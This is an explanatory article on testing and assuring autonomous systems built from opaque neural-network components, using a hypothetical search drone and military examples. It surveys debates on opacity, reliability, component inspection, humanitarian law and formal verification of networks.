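# Testing and assuring autonomous systems made of interacting opaque components

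## Opacity, components and what a tester is asked to show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that determines its own course of action within a given task, without a person directing each step. Drones, driverless cars and some weapons are examples. Engineers usually build these systems from several components, often from different suppliers. Many of the components are now neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules. Testing and assurance is the work of establishing how such a system will behave before people rely on it. This is difficult when testers cannot follow how a component turns inputs into outputs, and combining several such components raises further questions. Groups of language models that pass work to one another present the same problem.

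A hypothetical unmanned aircraft searches farmland for vehicles using components from three companies. The first supplies the detector, a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images. The second supplies the tracker, which works out which detections in successive images belong to the same vehicle. The third supplies the route planner, also a neural network, which picks the next point to fly to. Researchers have published working versions of all three components. A government test team has to judge the finished aircraft.

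### From one image to one turn

The camera photographs the edge of a field, where a car stands half under a tree. The example's detector and tracker use the settings that *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives for drone video. The detector is a small network with about three million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each vehicle, it outputs a box around the vehicle, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a code of 64 numbers that describes the vehicle's appearance.

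The tracker sorts these detections by score. It treats 0.60 and above as strong, 0.30 to 0.60 as weak, and discards the rest. Only a strong detection can start a new track, which stays tentative until three consecutive matches confirm it. If the car scores 0.62 in the first image and the branches then lower its score to 0.58, the tracker drops the tentative track, because weak detections can extend only confirmed tracks. A change of 0.04 in a score that nobody can fully explain therefore determines whether the planner receives any sign of the car.

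If the score holds and the tracker confirms the car, the next step is a map that divides the ground into cells and gives each cell a probability of containing a vehicle. Moon, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *IA-TIGRIS*, flew a search planner built around such a map on two kinds of drone. Their software updates each cell by Bayes' theorem, using a table that gives, for each range, how often the detector reports an object that is there and how often it reports nothing when the ground is empty. In an invented example, a cell stands at 10%, and the detector finds 90% of real vehicles and raises a false alarm over 5% of empty cells. If the detector reports a vehicle, the new probability is (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 67%. If the false-alarm rate in evening light is really 20%, the right answer is 33%, but the map still shows 67%. If the detector reports nothing, the same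 table lowers the cell from 10% to about 1%. But if haze means the detector finds only half of real vehicles, the true figure is between 5% and 6%, and the aircraft leaves behind ground that it has not properly searched. Moon and colleagues warn of both needless second visits and too much confidence in areas already seen.

The planner reads the map and outputs a waypoint. A cell at 67% is more uncertain than a cell at 10%, so for a planner built to reduce uncertainty, another look at the 67% cell is worth more, and the aircraft banks left. Moon and colleagues' planner is ordinary software that searches through possible paths, but some planners are learned. *Fast Neural-Network Approximation of Active Target Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a network, trained on a conventional planner's routes, that predicts the next waypoint directly.

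The turn changes what the camera photographs next, and so what the detector, the tracker and the planner receive. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change its later inputs. The loop runs through two interfaces, the points where one company's output becomes another company's input. Boxes and scores cross the first, and confirmed vehicles cross the second. These outputs look simple, but their meaning changes with conditions. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) therefore treats the detector's reliability as varying with the surroundings and the state of the aircraft, and updates its estimate of that reliability with experience.

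### Kinds of opacity

Whether a system is opaque depends on who is looking at it. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything relevant to explaining its behaviour. A component is therefore opaque when its inputs and outputs are visible but the people who must judge it cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Zednik also distinguishes a system's creators from its examiners, who test or audit it, because the two groups have different knowledge and need different explanations.

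Chou and colleagues' tracker is opaque to a tester, although its designers understand it. In their examples, four vehicles kept their identity numbers after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic-light board and a toll-station roof, but a fifth, out of sight for 50 frames, came back with a new number. The designers can explain the difference by one setting, which makes the tracker delete any track after 30 missed frames. A tester who had only the finished program would see some vehicles keep their numbers and others lose them, and would have to stage many disappearances to find the limit.

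Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in 2016 and argued that different forms call for different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) lists them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine-learning algorithms produce at scale. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes the third as a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and human-scale reasoning. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, an article mostly about military use, Wood and Rebera (2026) also distinguish between systems that are understandable in principle but too big for anyone to go through in practice and systems that no one, whether developer or user, is in a position to understand.

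The test team could meet all four kinds of opacity on one aircraft. If the detector company will not release its training data or parameters, the problem is secrecy, and better purchase terms would solve it. If the team has the planner's files but nobody who can read them, the problem is lack of skill, which hiring or training would solve. Neither remedy solves the problem of size. An engineer may be able to inspect all three million of the detector's parameters, but they interact in non-linear ways, and Zednik points out that what a network has learned often does not correspond to individual parameters. Wood and Rebera add that a supplier may retrain a network within weeks or months, so a full review is out of date before anyone finishes it.

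Opacity in principle is harder to define. Wood and Rebera give three grounds for it: the mathematics or natural laws behind a system may not yet be known, the layers of a network may have no meaning that people can identify, and a system may have authority to rewrite its own program during operation. The first two partly reflect present knowledge, and better methods could reduce them. On Zednik's reading, Humphreys meant impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so the line between "too big to understand" and "impossible to understand" moves as tools improve. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, which treats the opacity of a network's inference separately from that of its training, remarks that in a sense such networks are not opaque at all. This is true of the arithmetic, since a computer can print out every step, but the printout does not help a tester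 who wants to know why the score fell from 0.62 to 0.58.

Splitting the work between three companies creates opacity that none of the four kinds quite describes. The detector company knows what images it trained on, the tracker company knows its 30-frame rule, and the planner company knows which maps its network practised on. Each is the creator of one part and an outsider to the other two, and there may be no one who knows the whole aircraft as its creator.

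Some opacity is also a matter of choice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the people who deploy a system control how opaque it is through the algorithm they pick, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that claims of opacity therefore deserve some suspicion. In route planning, for example, Moon and colleagues adapted a learned planner to their own search task and found that it removed 37.8% less uncertainty from the map than their conventional planner did. Because they designed the winning planner, the comparison is weak evidence about learned planners in general, but it shows that a buyer may have an explainable alternative. The study also shows that people can learn how an opaque network behaves by examining its output. Moon and colleagues studied the learned planner's routes and found that it kept choosing nearby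 cells of moderate value over distant ones of high value.

### The vocabulary of testing, and its levels

Testers use several words that outsiders tend to treat as synonyms. The definitions in Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, keep them apart:

- A test checks one specific function against pass/fail criteria. Does the tracker delete a track after 30 missed frames?
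- An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use and ends in an overall judgement.
- Verification is a check against the specification: did the builders build the thing right?
- Validation is a check against what the user needs: did they build the right thing?
- Assurance provides a compelling case that the system or algorithm is trustworthy.

The 30-frame rule is easy to verify because someone wrote it down, but nobody wrote down what a half-hidden car looks like. Dstl explains that a learned component's training data express part of the requirement, and only approximately, which breaks the usual chain from a high-level aim down to a checkable detail. Validation has a different weakness, since the aircraft might meet every written requirement and still be useless to a search team that needs to find people on foot.

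Assurance is wider than the other four because it draws on evidence about how the makers worked as well as about the product. Dstl wants that evidence to include attempts to make the system misbehave, and says that a team which finds no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough. Assurance gives a decision-maker a reasoned degree of confidence, not a guarantee, and that confidence has to be greater where failure is more likely, where its consequences are worse, or where many copies will run for years.

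Testers commonly gather evidence in two ways. In black-box testing, they judge a component or system only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. In component inspection, they draw conclusions from a component's code, parameters, training data or internal activity. When a design is closed, testers tend to rely on black-box testing. Dstl describes this for commercial computing hardware, whose makers seldom share their designs, and warns that the results then support confidence mainly in the specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware tested. Any change to that combination requires new tests.

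Testers can do this work at several levels. Dstl's guide moves up from the algorithm, with its data and hardware, to the system of systems. Applied to the search aircraft, the levels look like this:

| Level | What it takes in | A question at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The detector, the tracker or the planner alone | What share of the vehicles in a set of test images does the detector find? |
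| Integration | The components wired together, with any monitors and fallbacks | What does the planner output when the camera fails and detections stop? |
| System | The complete aircraft, its operators and its surroundings | Does it search the area and stay inside it, in the weather it will meet? |
| System of systems | The aircraft together with others that share its airspace | What happens when it meets another maker's search aircraft? |

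For simplicity, the guide mostly assumes that each integration contains a single algorithm, though it acknowledges that real integrations may contain several. The search aircraft has two learned components in one loop, so this assumption does not cover it.

Testers also move between levels for practical reasons. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft whose learned controller steers it into another aircraft. The team soon found the whole system difficult to test together, mainly because of target perception. They wrote a script that projected a virtual target, 1.7 metres wide, onto the camera image, first stationary and then moving. They then flew against a real target aircraft, with a pilot adding evasive manoeuvres. The virtual flights showed how the controller behaved when given clean target positions, but its behaviour with positions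 from real perception still had to be tested in the last stage.

The US military distinguishes developmental testing from operational testing. Developmental testing checks components, subsystems and their integration against technical specifications. Operational testing measures whether representative users can carry out a mission with the system in realistic conditions. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Department of the Air Force, found no clear line between the two for AI. It also found that the testing tools available at the time measured a model's accuracy in isolation and did not yet fully address system-level testing.

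### The tester's problem

A run is one complete operation of the aircraft, from launch to landing. The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions (weather, terrain, altitudes and types of vehicle) in which people are meant to use the system and for which testers have gathered evidence. Let R be the set of all possible runs inside the envelope. The testers observe a finite number of them, r₁ to rₙ, and may also have some evidence E from inside the components. They have to use r₁ to rₙ and any such evidence to justify a claim about the runs in R that they did not observe.

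The unit has to be a run because the system is a closed loop, in which each turn of the aircraft determines which images come next. A set of images, however large, leaves this out. The evidence needed also depends on the form of the claim. "The aircraft leaves its assigned area in fewer than one flight in a thousand" is a claim about a rate, and observed flights are evidence about it to the extent that their mix of conditions resembles that of future flights. "The aircraft never leaves its assigned area" covers every member of R, and no finite list of successful flights can establish it without some further reason, such as a proof or a physical limit. The suppliers' own results concern images for the detector company and maps for the planner company, so someone has to argue from those results to a claim about flights.

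Testers also can't expect a system to encounter only the conditions its training covered. The National Academies say deployed models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data and to behave in unanticipated ways.

People who work on the problem disagree about what could justify inferring how a system will behave in unobserved runs from how it behaved in observed ones. Some think the problem of opacity is overstated and a good enough record of reliable performance suffices, which is close to what Nathan Wood has argued about military systems. Others think testers must see inside the components, because otherwise no one can say what each will do with new inputs. Some of them want every supplier to provide a contract that guarantees a component's behaviour as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions. A third group thinks testers can be confident only in the assembled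 system, based on its behaviour, design, limits and record in use, which an assurance case combines in a written argument. Some conclude that no obtainable evidence would be enough for certain combinations of opaque components, so nobody should field them.

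## The view that opacity is overstated and reliable performance is enough

The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense both list explainability among the things that matter when armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons. Researchers in explainable AI try to provide it through methods that show people why a system produced a particular output. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, warns against expecting too much from these methods. His argument has three steps:

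1. Most autonomous weapons in use contain no AI, so there is no AI to explain.
2. Most military systems that do contain AI use programs simple enough for people to follow.
3. Some systems are truly opaque, but explanations of their behaviour help the engineers who design and repair them far more than the soldiers who use them.

In Wood's view, soldiers need predictability. A soldier who knows when a weapon will work and when it will fail, and acts on that knowledge, can use it lawfully without knowing why it behaves as it does. Wood assumes that states act in good faith and review new weapons for legality, and he does not consider systems that keep learning during a mission.

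### Weapons with simple triggers

Wood counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention, which is also how the Red Cross and the Department of Defense use the term. Many weapons have met this definition for decades. According to Wood, the following types react to a few physical quantities:

| Weapon | What it measures | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Radio emissions | Sources whose signals match those of radar stations or jammers |
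| Anti-tank munition | Ground vibration, sound or high-frequency radar returns | Armour and other heavy vehicles |
| Close-in defence gun | Mainly speed and heading | Incoming objects whose speed and heading mark them as threats |

Testers can check a rule this short directly. A hypothetical ship's gun might fire at any object approaching faster than 200 metres per second on a course that will pass within 100 metres of the ship. Testers can send targets past at 190 and 210 metres per second, and at distances of 90 and 110 metres, and see whether the gun follows the rule. They cannot check the learned detector on the search aircraft this way, because nobody can list the features of an image that moved its score from 0.62 to 0.58.

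A weapon that follows a simple rule can still be dangerous. The same gun would fire at a friendly jet on the wrong course, and Wood notes that many missile-defence systems can also intercept fast aircraft and kill the people aboard. But a crew that knows the rule can foresee this mistake and take steps to prevent it.

Wood's claim about military AI has less support. He describes many current and near-future programs as rudimentary and probably transparent, but he gives no count. He was also writing just after the United States announced plans to use thousands of new autonomous systems within two years. His main example of an opaque system is the AI pilots from a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They outperformed human pilots in several areas of close-range air combat. Wood thinks their opacity matters little because a fight between jet fighters offers much less opportunity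 to attack the wrong target. That reasoning depends on the task and would not apply to an armed aircraft searching farmland where cars, tractors and military vehicles share roads.

### Who needs an explanation

If nobody supervises a weapon during its mission, there is no one to read an explanation. Engineers could prepare one beforehand, but it would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter an object. Wood concludes that such an explanation would be either too long to use or incomplete.

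Wood sees other problems with explanations where a person can approve or stop an attack. A short explanation can mislead. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, an image classifier processes a photograph of a dog, and a heat map marks the parts of the image that count as evidence for a Siberian husky. A second map marks the evidence for a transverse flute and looks almost the same. A soldier who saw only the husky map might well find it convincing. A fuller explanation would take too long to read in combat and might require training in computer science. Wood also fears that commanders will treat explainability as a box to tick and neglect training the people who work with the system.

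Wood supports this with the case of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system was not opaque in principle. Wood blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and poor communication between units. The case is good evidence that explainable equipment does not prevent disasters by itself, but it is little evidence about whether explanations would help with equipment that is much harder to understand.

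Wood accepts that explanations help engineers find faults, before a system enters service and after it makes a mistake. Testers look for faults too, so their work is closer to the engineers' than to the soldiers'. Even if Wood is right about soldiers, his argument gives a test team no reason to ignore what it could learn by looking inside a component.

### Reliability without an explanation

The idea that people can rely on something they cannot explain also has support in philosophy. Reliabilists hold that a person has good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the person does not understand the process. Most people who read a thermometer cannot explain how it works, but they still have good grounds for believing what it shows.

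Medicine relies on this kind of justification. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. If careful trials are a better guide than theory, preferring a less accurate diagnostic program because doctors can explain it may lead to avoidable deaths.

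Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that opaque medical programs pose less of a problem for knowledge than many scholars believe. They propose computational reliabilism, an approach based on indicators that a program is reliable. *Transparent AI* (2021), a commentary on their article, reports that they consider transparency methods necessary but not sufficient for trust, since even adding an interpretable model does not fully overcome the opacity.

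Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but point to a gap between good grounds for believing something (epistemic justification) and good grounds for acting on it (normative justification). For example, if a weapon's detector is right 95 times in 100 when it labels a vehicle as military, a soldier has good grounds for believing the label. Whether those grounds are good enough for firing depends on who might be in the vehicles it mislabels.

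The medical comparison also suggests that testing one component is a weak guide to how the whole system will perform. Laboratory and animal tests are unreliable guides to what a drug will do in people, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Doctors can trust aspirin without an explanation of how it works because researchers have measured its effects in people. The detector company's results on test images are like the laboratory tests, and complete flights are like the trials in people.

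### Human minds as black boxes

People are opaque too. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer and US Army reservist, describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They attributed their answer to the design of the box or their mother's shopping habits, and none mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly left them with the photograph they had rejected. They noticed only 25% of the time, and those who did not notice readily gave reasons for choosing it.

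Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false. He gave sensible reasons, such as the small number of missiles and the newness of the warning system, but he also mentioned a gut feeling, and Kovite thinks the feeling probably influenced him more. If she is right, armed forces already depend on people who cannot accurately explain their decisions, and it seems inconsistent to demand accurate explanations from a machine.

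Kovite draws the opposite lesson. She wants machines that can explain themselves so that others can correct them, because people's explanations hide their errors. Her example is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. Before the strike, a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning, but her evidence concerns people, and she gives no example of a machine doing better in a comparable case.

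### Handlers and dogs

Wood proposes that soldiers work with an opaque system as a handler works with a combat dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but learns through long training when it will obey and when it might not, and takes responsibility for its mistakes. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy. One kind means Buddy knows there is food nearby, and Wood has to leash him at once because some human food is poisonous to dogs. A stranger who had read that this kind of sniffing is "faster and more frantic" would not know what to compare it with. Wood therefore expects a handler to predict a dog's behaviour better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do.

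In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) sketches how this could work. Future handlers would attend the system's training, study its data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. They would accompany it on missions and have a say in how engineers repair or retrain it. Wood qualifies the comparison by saying that familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. An explanation could help a handler who already knows a system well or give that handler false confidence, and Wood leaves that question to research on real teams.

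Armed forces could fairly easily test Wood's main claim, that handlers can predict what opaque machines will do. They could describe new situations to a handler, ask what the system will do in each, and then run the system to check the answers. Wood reports no such trial, so the evidence for the claim is still mostly the comparison with dogs.

That comparison fails in several ways, some of which Wood points out himself. A dog's mistake usually arises from one particular situation, but a network's mistake may reveal a fault in every copy, and connected systems can spread an error across many machines. The frequent retraining that Wood and Rebera describe also means that the handler is repeatedly given what is in effect a new dog. On the search aircraft, the detector company might update its part while the other two companies changed nothing. The aircraft would look the same but might turn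 towards different parts of a field, and some of what the handler had learned about it would be wrong.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

Wood's view depends mainly on systems being predictable, so someone has to show that they are. Arthur Holland Michel, writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gave the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier or an ordinary computer program. Operators need to know what the drone *would* do in each kind of situation it might meet.

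This reply is fair, but it makes the testers' job harder. A test team can cover the range of speeds and courses that define a situation for the ship's gun, but it can try only a tiny share of the images that a camera-based detector could receive. Even from a long run of successes, testers cannot tell whether the system succeeded for a reason that will still apply when conditions change.

Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of dying more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used the estimates to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed care. Tests on past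 records could not reveal this danger, since the estimates agreed with them.

The same thing could happen to a weapon. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise tanks partly by the tracks they leave in mud. It passes every trial during a wet spring and then fails on dry, hard ground. A reliabilist can answer that reliability always depends on conditions, and that the testers should have included dry ground. But the testers are much less likely to think of dry ground if they don't know that the detector relies on tracks.

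### Limits on where and how people use a system

Wood (2026) would address this remaining uncertainty by restricting use. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, he argues that people can control a weapon through limits they set before launch, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Commanders can also choose the time and place of an attack, set the weapon to switch itself off after an hour, and decide which sensor readings it must have before it fires. Wood thinks human control belongs in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

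His main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by millimetre-wave radar, sound and ground vibration. The Brimstone missile and the BAT submunition use all three methods between them. Such a weapon can distinguish a tank from a car but perhaps not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Commanders who know this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may still be.

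Limits on range, explosive power and operating time reduce the possible harm even if nobody understands the software, provided that the software cannot override them. But keeping a weapon away from bulldozers works only if someone already knows that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks. People can predict this mistake for a weapon that senses noise and weight, since bulldozers are also loud and heavy. A learned camera detector might instead mistake a shadow or a pattern of paint for a tank, and nobody may have thought to test for that. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make or why, so it may be impossible to set limits that would prevent those mistakes.

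Wood also recommends combining sensors and having the weapon fire only if several agree. This helps most when the sensors make different mistakes. If two sensors each mistake 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.25% of civilian vehicles. But a bulldozer could fool both the sound sensor and the vibration sensor, so the second sensor might add almost no protection for bulldozers. Wood suggests adding a camera, which makes sense because a bulldozer doesn't look much like a tank, although the camera could reintroduce an opaque component.

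### What Wood and Rebera concede

In July 2026, Wood and Rebera accept that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle, at least in core aspects of their training and operation. They make exceptions for symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and for some small models. Wood had already written in 2024 that deep neural networks tend to be opaque in principle. The newer article mainly changes the claim about how common opacity is, describing the kinds of AI now spreading through society and critical fields as opaque in both ways.

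The concession doesn't affect Wood's point about weapons without AI, since the gun that reacts to speed and heading is still easy to understand. His claim that most military AI is simple holds up less well, because it described the systems of its time and becomes less true as armed forces add large networks.

Wood and Rebera now hold a weaker version of the claim that explanations mainly serve designers. In 2024, Wood doubted that anyone could usefully review explanations before an unsupervised mission. Wood and Rebera now say that explainability can help commanders decide what limits a system needs, though they still think no technical method can replace a commander's judgement.

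The largest change is in the advice to commanders. In 2024 Wood argued that predictability could be enough to justify using a weapon. Wood and Rebera now say that, other things being equal, the default should be not to deploy an opaque system. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down under pressure, and think a commander who ends the day with plenty of it left delegated too soon. In their view, she should turn to an opaque system only when she expects to run out of judgement before she has made all her important decisions, and when neither a deterministic system nor other people can take on enough of the decisions.

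They also say that a commander should not deploy a system without some understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious those mistakes could be. Few commanders could find this out themselves, so most would have to get it from the people who built and tested the system.

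## The view that testers must see inside the components

Commanders may depend on testers to learn what mistakes an opaque system could make. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) doubt that testers can find this out from the system's outputs alone. Their paper, *Trustworthy Autonomy*, is a roadmap for military testers from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the US government. They argue that testers who do not know how a system makes its decisions have no sound basis for predicting what it will do in situations they have not tried.

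### From tested cases to untested ones

A system might meet far too many situations for testers to try them all, so they usually have to try some and generalise to the rest. Porter and colleagues point out that generalising always requires a model, meaning an understanding of which factors change the outcome and how. The less testers understand, the less they can generalise from each result, and the more tests they need.

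Flight testing shows how much a good model helps. Engineers understand aerodynamics well enough to predict where an aircraft will reach its limits, so they fly it near those limits and infer that it is safe between them. The same aerodynamics applies to the next aircraft. Testers have no comparable model of how neural networks make decisions, because two networks trained for the same task may rely on different features of the same scene.

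Porter and colleagues also compare two landmines, one that reacts to pressure and one that combines data from several kinds of sensor. Both make the same decision: whether to explode. Testers know what sets off the pressure mine, so they can say without a trial that it will not distinguish a soldier from a farmer. They would have to measure what the other mine can distinguish.

Testers who know how a component works can predict its behaviour in cases they haven't tested. Suppose the search aircraft's camera takes 30 images a second, so that under its 30-frame rule the tracker loses any vehicle hidden for more than a second. Once a few trials confirm that the program follows this rule, the team can use an obstacle's length and a vehicle's speed to calculate whether the tracker will lose the vehicle. At an untested 15-metre bridge, for example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is hidden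 for 1.5 seconds, so the tracker will lose it, but at 20 metres per second the car is hidden for only 0.75 seconds, so the tracker can keep it.

The team has no such rule for the detector. If it finds 95 out of 100 cars parked beside trees in June, its result in November will depend on which features it uses to find them, and the team does not know what those are. Porter and colleagues give the example of a driverless car trained where the edge of the road usually coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb. The car may learn to detect the rise and pass every test, then use the same method at a cliff, where there is no rise, and drive off. The testers would have been wrong about what that method was.

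For this reason, Porter and colleagues want testers to look for surprises as well as failures. An unexpected success also shows that the testers' model is wrong, whereas commanders can plan around bad but predictable behaviour. Porter and colleagues agree with Wood that predictability is what matters, but think testers need to understand a system's decisions to achieve it.

The claim that testers must see inside the components is too strong as a general rule. If a team could draw test flights at random from the flights the aircraft will really make, it could estimate the failure rate without understanding how the components work. The claim does hold when future conditions differ from test conditions in ways nobody can list, which is common in war.

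### Getting a model of the system

Porter and colleagues want testers to obtain a model of how the system decides and then check that the model is right. Testers can often get this model from the design of ordinary software, but for neural networks they have to infer it from data. A rough model may be enough to reject a bad design early. For example, if testers learn that a car finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, they can predict that it will fail on dirt roads and send it back before paying for a long trial.

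Porter and colleagues suggest testing a system with several components by feeding artificial inputs to each component and then to longer and longer chains. On the search aircraft, the team could give the tracker invented boxes and scores, then run the detector and tracker together on images, then add the planner. Porter and colleagues advise against assuming that the whole system works because each component passed, since components can interact and feed back into one another.

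This is harder for a closed-loop system such as the search aircraft, because recorded images don't change in response to its turns. The team could use a simulator, but they can't judge whether it is realistic enough without knowing which details affect the aircraft's decisions, and they wanted to use the simulator to find that out.

Suppliers can also prevent testers from seeing inside the components. Porter and colleagues report that the programmes they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let them fit recording instruments that might expose the algorithms. They want the Department of Defense to buy rights to the decision software and the data it produces, but acknowledge that the department has failed to get such rights before and that suppliers have good reason to resist.

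### The legal argument

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, makes a related argument in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). International humanitarian law, which governs how people may fight, sets three requirements for attacks that he thinks are hard to meet with an opaque system:

- Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians by reasonable judgement. Sullivan thinks AI may do this better than people when a target's status settles the matter. It is harder when a civilian may be taking a direct part in the fighting. A US naval handbook says that international law does not define direct participation, and that combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the available facts. A commander who does not know which facts led to an output will find this difficult.
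- Proportionality requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. The advantage changes with the wider campaign, and Germany has said that it cannot be calculated in the abstract. If an opaque system did the weighing, the commander could not tell how.
- Precautions include verifying that the target is a military one. Sullivan doubts that commanders can do this if they do not know what information made the system select it.

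The search aircraft's detector only labels vehicles, so a commander would still do the weighing that proportionality requires. The point about precautions applies more directly, because the detector gives the commander a label and a score of 0.62 without any reasons the commander could check. But the commander could verify the target without understanding the detector, for example by sending a second aircraft with a different sensor.

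Sullivan is also concerned with a commander judging one output at a time, while testers need to know how a component behaves across many inputs. Explanations that help one may not help the other. His article shows that governments ask for less than he wants. The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on military AI calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation, but does not mention explainability.

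### Three methods and what they require

People who want to see inside components use several methods, which need different kinds of access:

| Method | What testers need | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The network's structure and parameters, a property to check and a time limit | A proof, a counterexample or no answer |
| Assume-guarantee reasoning | Models of some components and a safety requirement for the whole system | The conditions that the other components must meet |
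| Interpretability | The network's parameters, many inputs and a way to change its internal activity | Evidence that an internal feature causes some behaviour |

### Formal verification of a neural network

Formal verification tries to establish what a network does with every input in a region, which may contain infinitely many, whereas testing it on a thousand images shows only what it does with those images. The tester writes a property that defines the region, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than 1%, and the required output, such as a score of at least 0.60.

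A toy network shows how the tools work. Its only input, x, runs from −1 for a very dark image to 1 for a very bright one. It has two internal units. Unit a equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Unit b equals −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network's output is a score:

score = 0.62 − 0.015 × (a + b)

The tester wants to prove that the score never falls below 0.60. The tool starts with the limits on x and calculates limits for each layer in turn. It finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so it limits their sum to between 0 and 2 and the score to between 0.59 and 0.62. This does not prove the property, because 0.59 is below 0.60. But the limits are wider than necessary, because a and b can never both be large.

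The tool therefore splits the region at x = 0. In the dark half, a is always 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the score is at least 0.605. The same bound holds in the bright half, where b is always 0. Together, these bounds prove the property. If the multiplier were 0.03 instead of 0.015, the input x = 1 would give a score of 0.59, and the tool would return that input as a counterexample.

Engineers call this splitting "branch and bound". Each split creates more cases to check, and real networks have thousands or millions of units, so a tool may run out of time without showing whether the property holds.

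*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools compete on such problems. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so they settle disagreements between two tools by running the claimed counterexample through the network to see whether it breaks the property.

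Even this check can be uncertain, because computers round numbers and many tools do not account for the rounding. A score very close to the limit can pass on one machine and fail on another, so a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program on the aircraft.

The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and one of them has about 1.2 million inputs. The search aircraft's detector, with three million parameters, is within that range, but a tool that attempts a network may not solve every problem on it. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that existing methods worked only when a network had few neurons or when few of its inputs changed. An image has thousands of inputs that can change at once.

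The proof may also cover the wrong region of inputs. Small changes to every pixel are easy to specify, but the test team wants to know what happens when branches move across a car, which changes some pixels a lot and others not at all. One of the competition's benchmarks is designed to address this. It joins the network under test to another network that generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, so that the region can be defined by distances instead of pixels. The proof then covers the generated images, but someone still has to show that real images resemble them.

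Formal verification works best on networks with few inputs. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) applied it to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The version they studied used 45 networks, each with 300 internal units. Each network received five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and recommended either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

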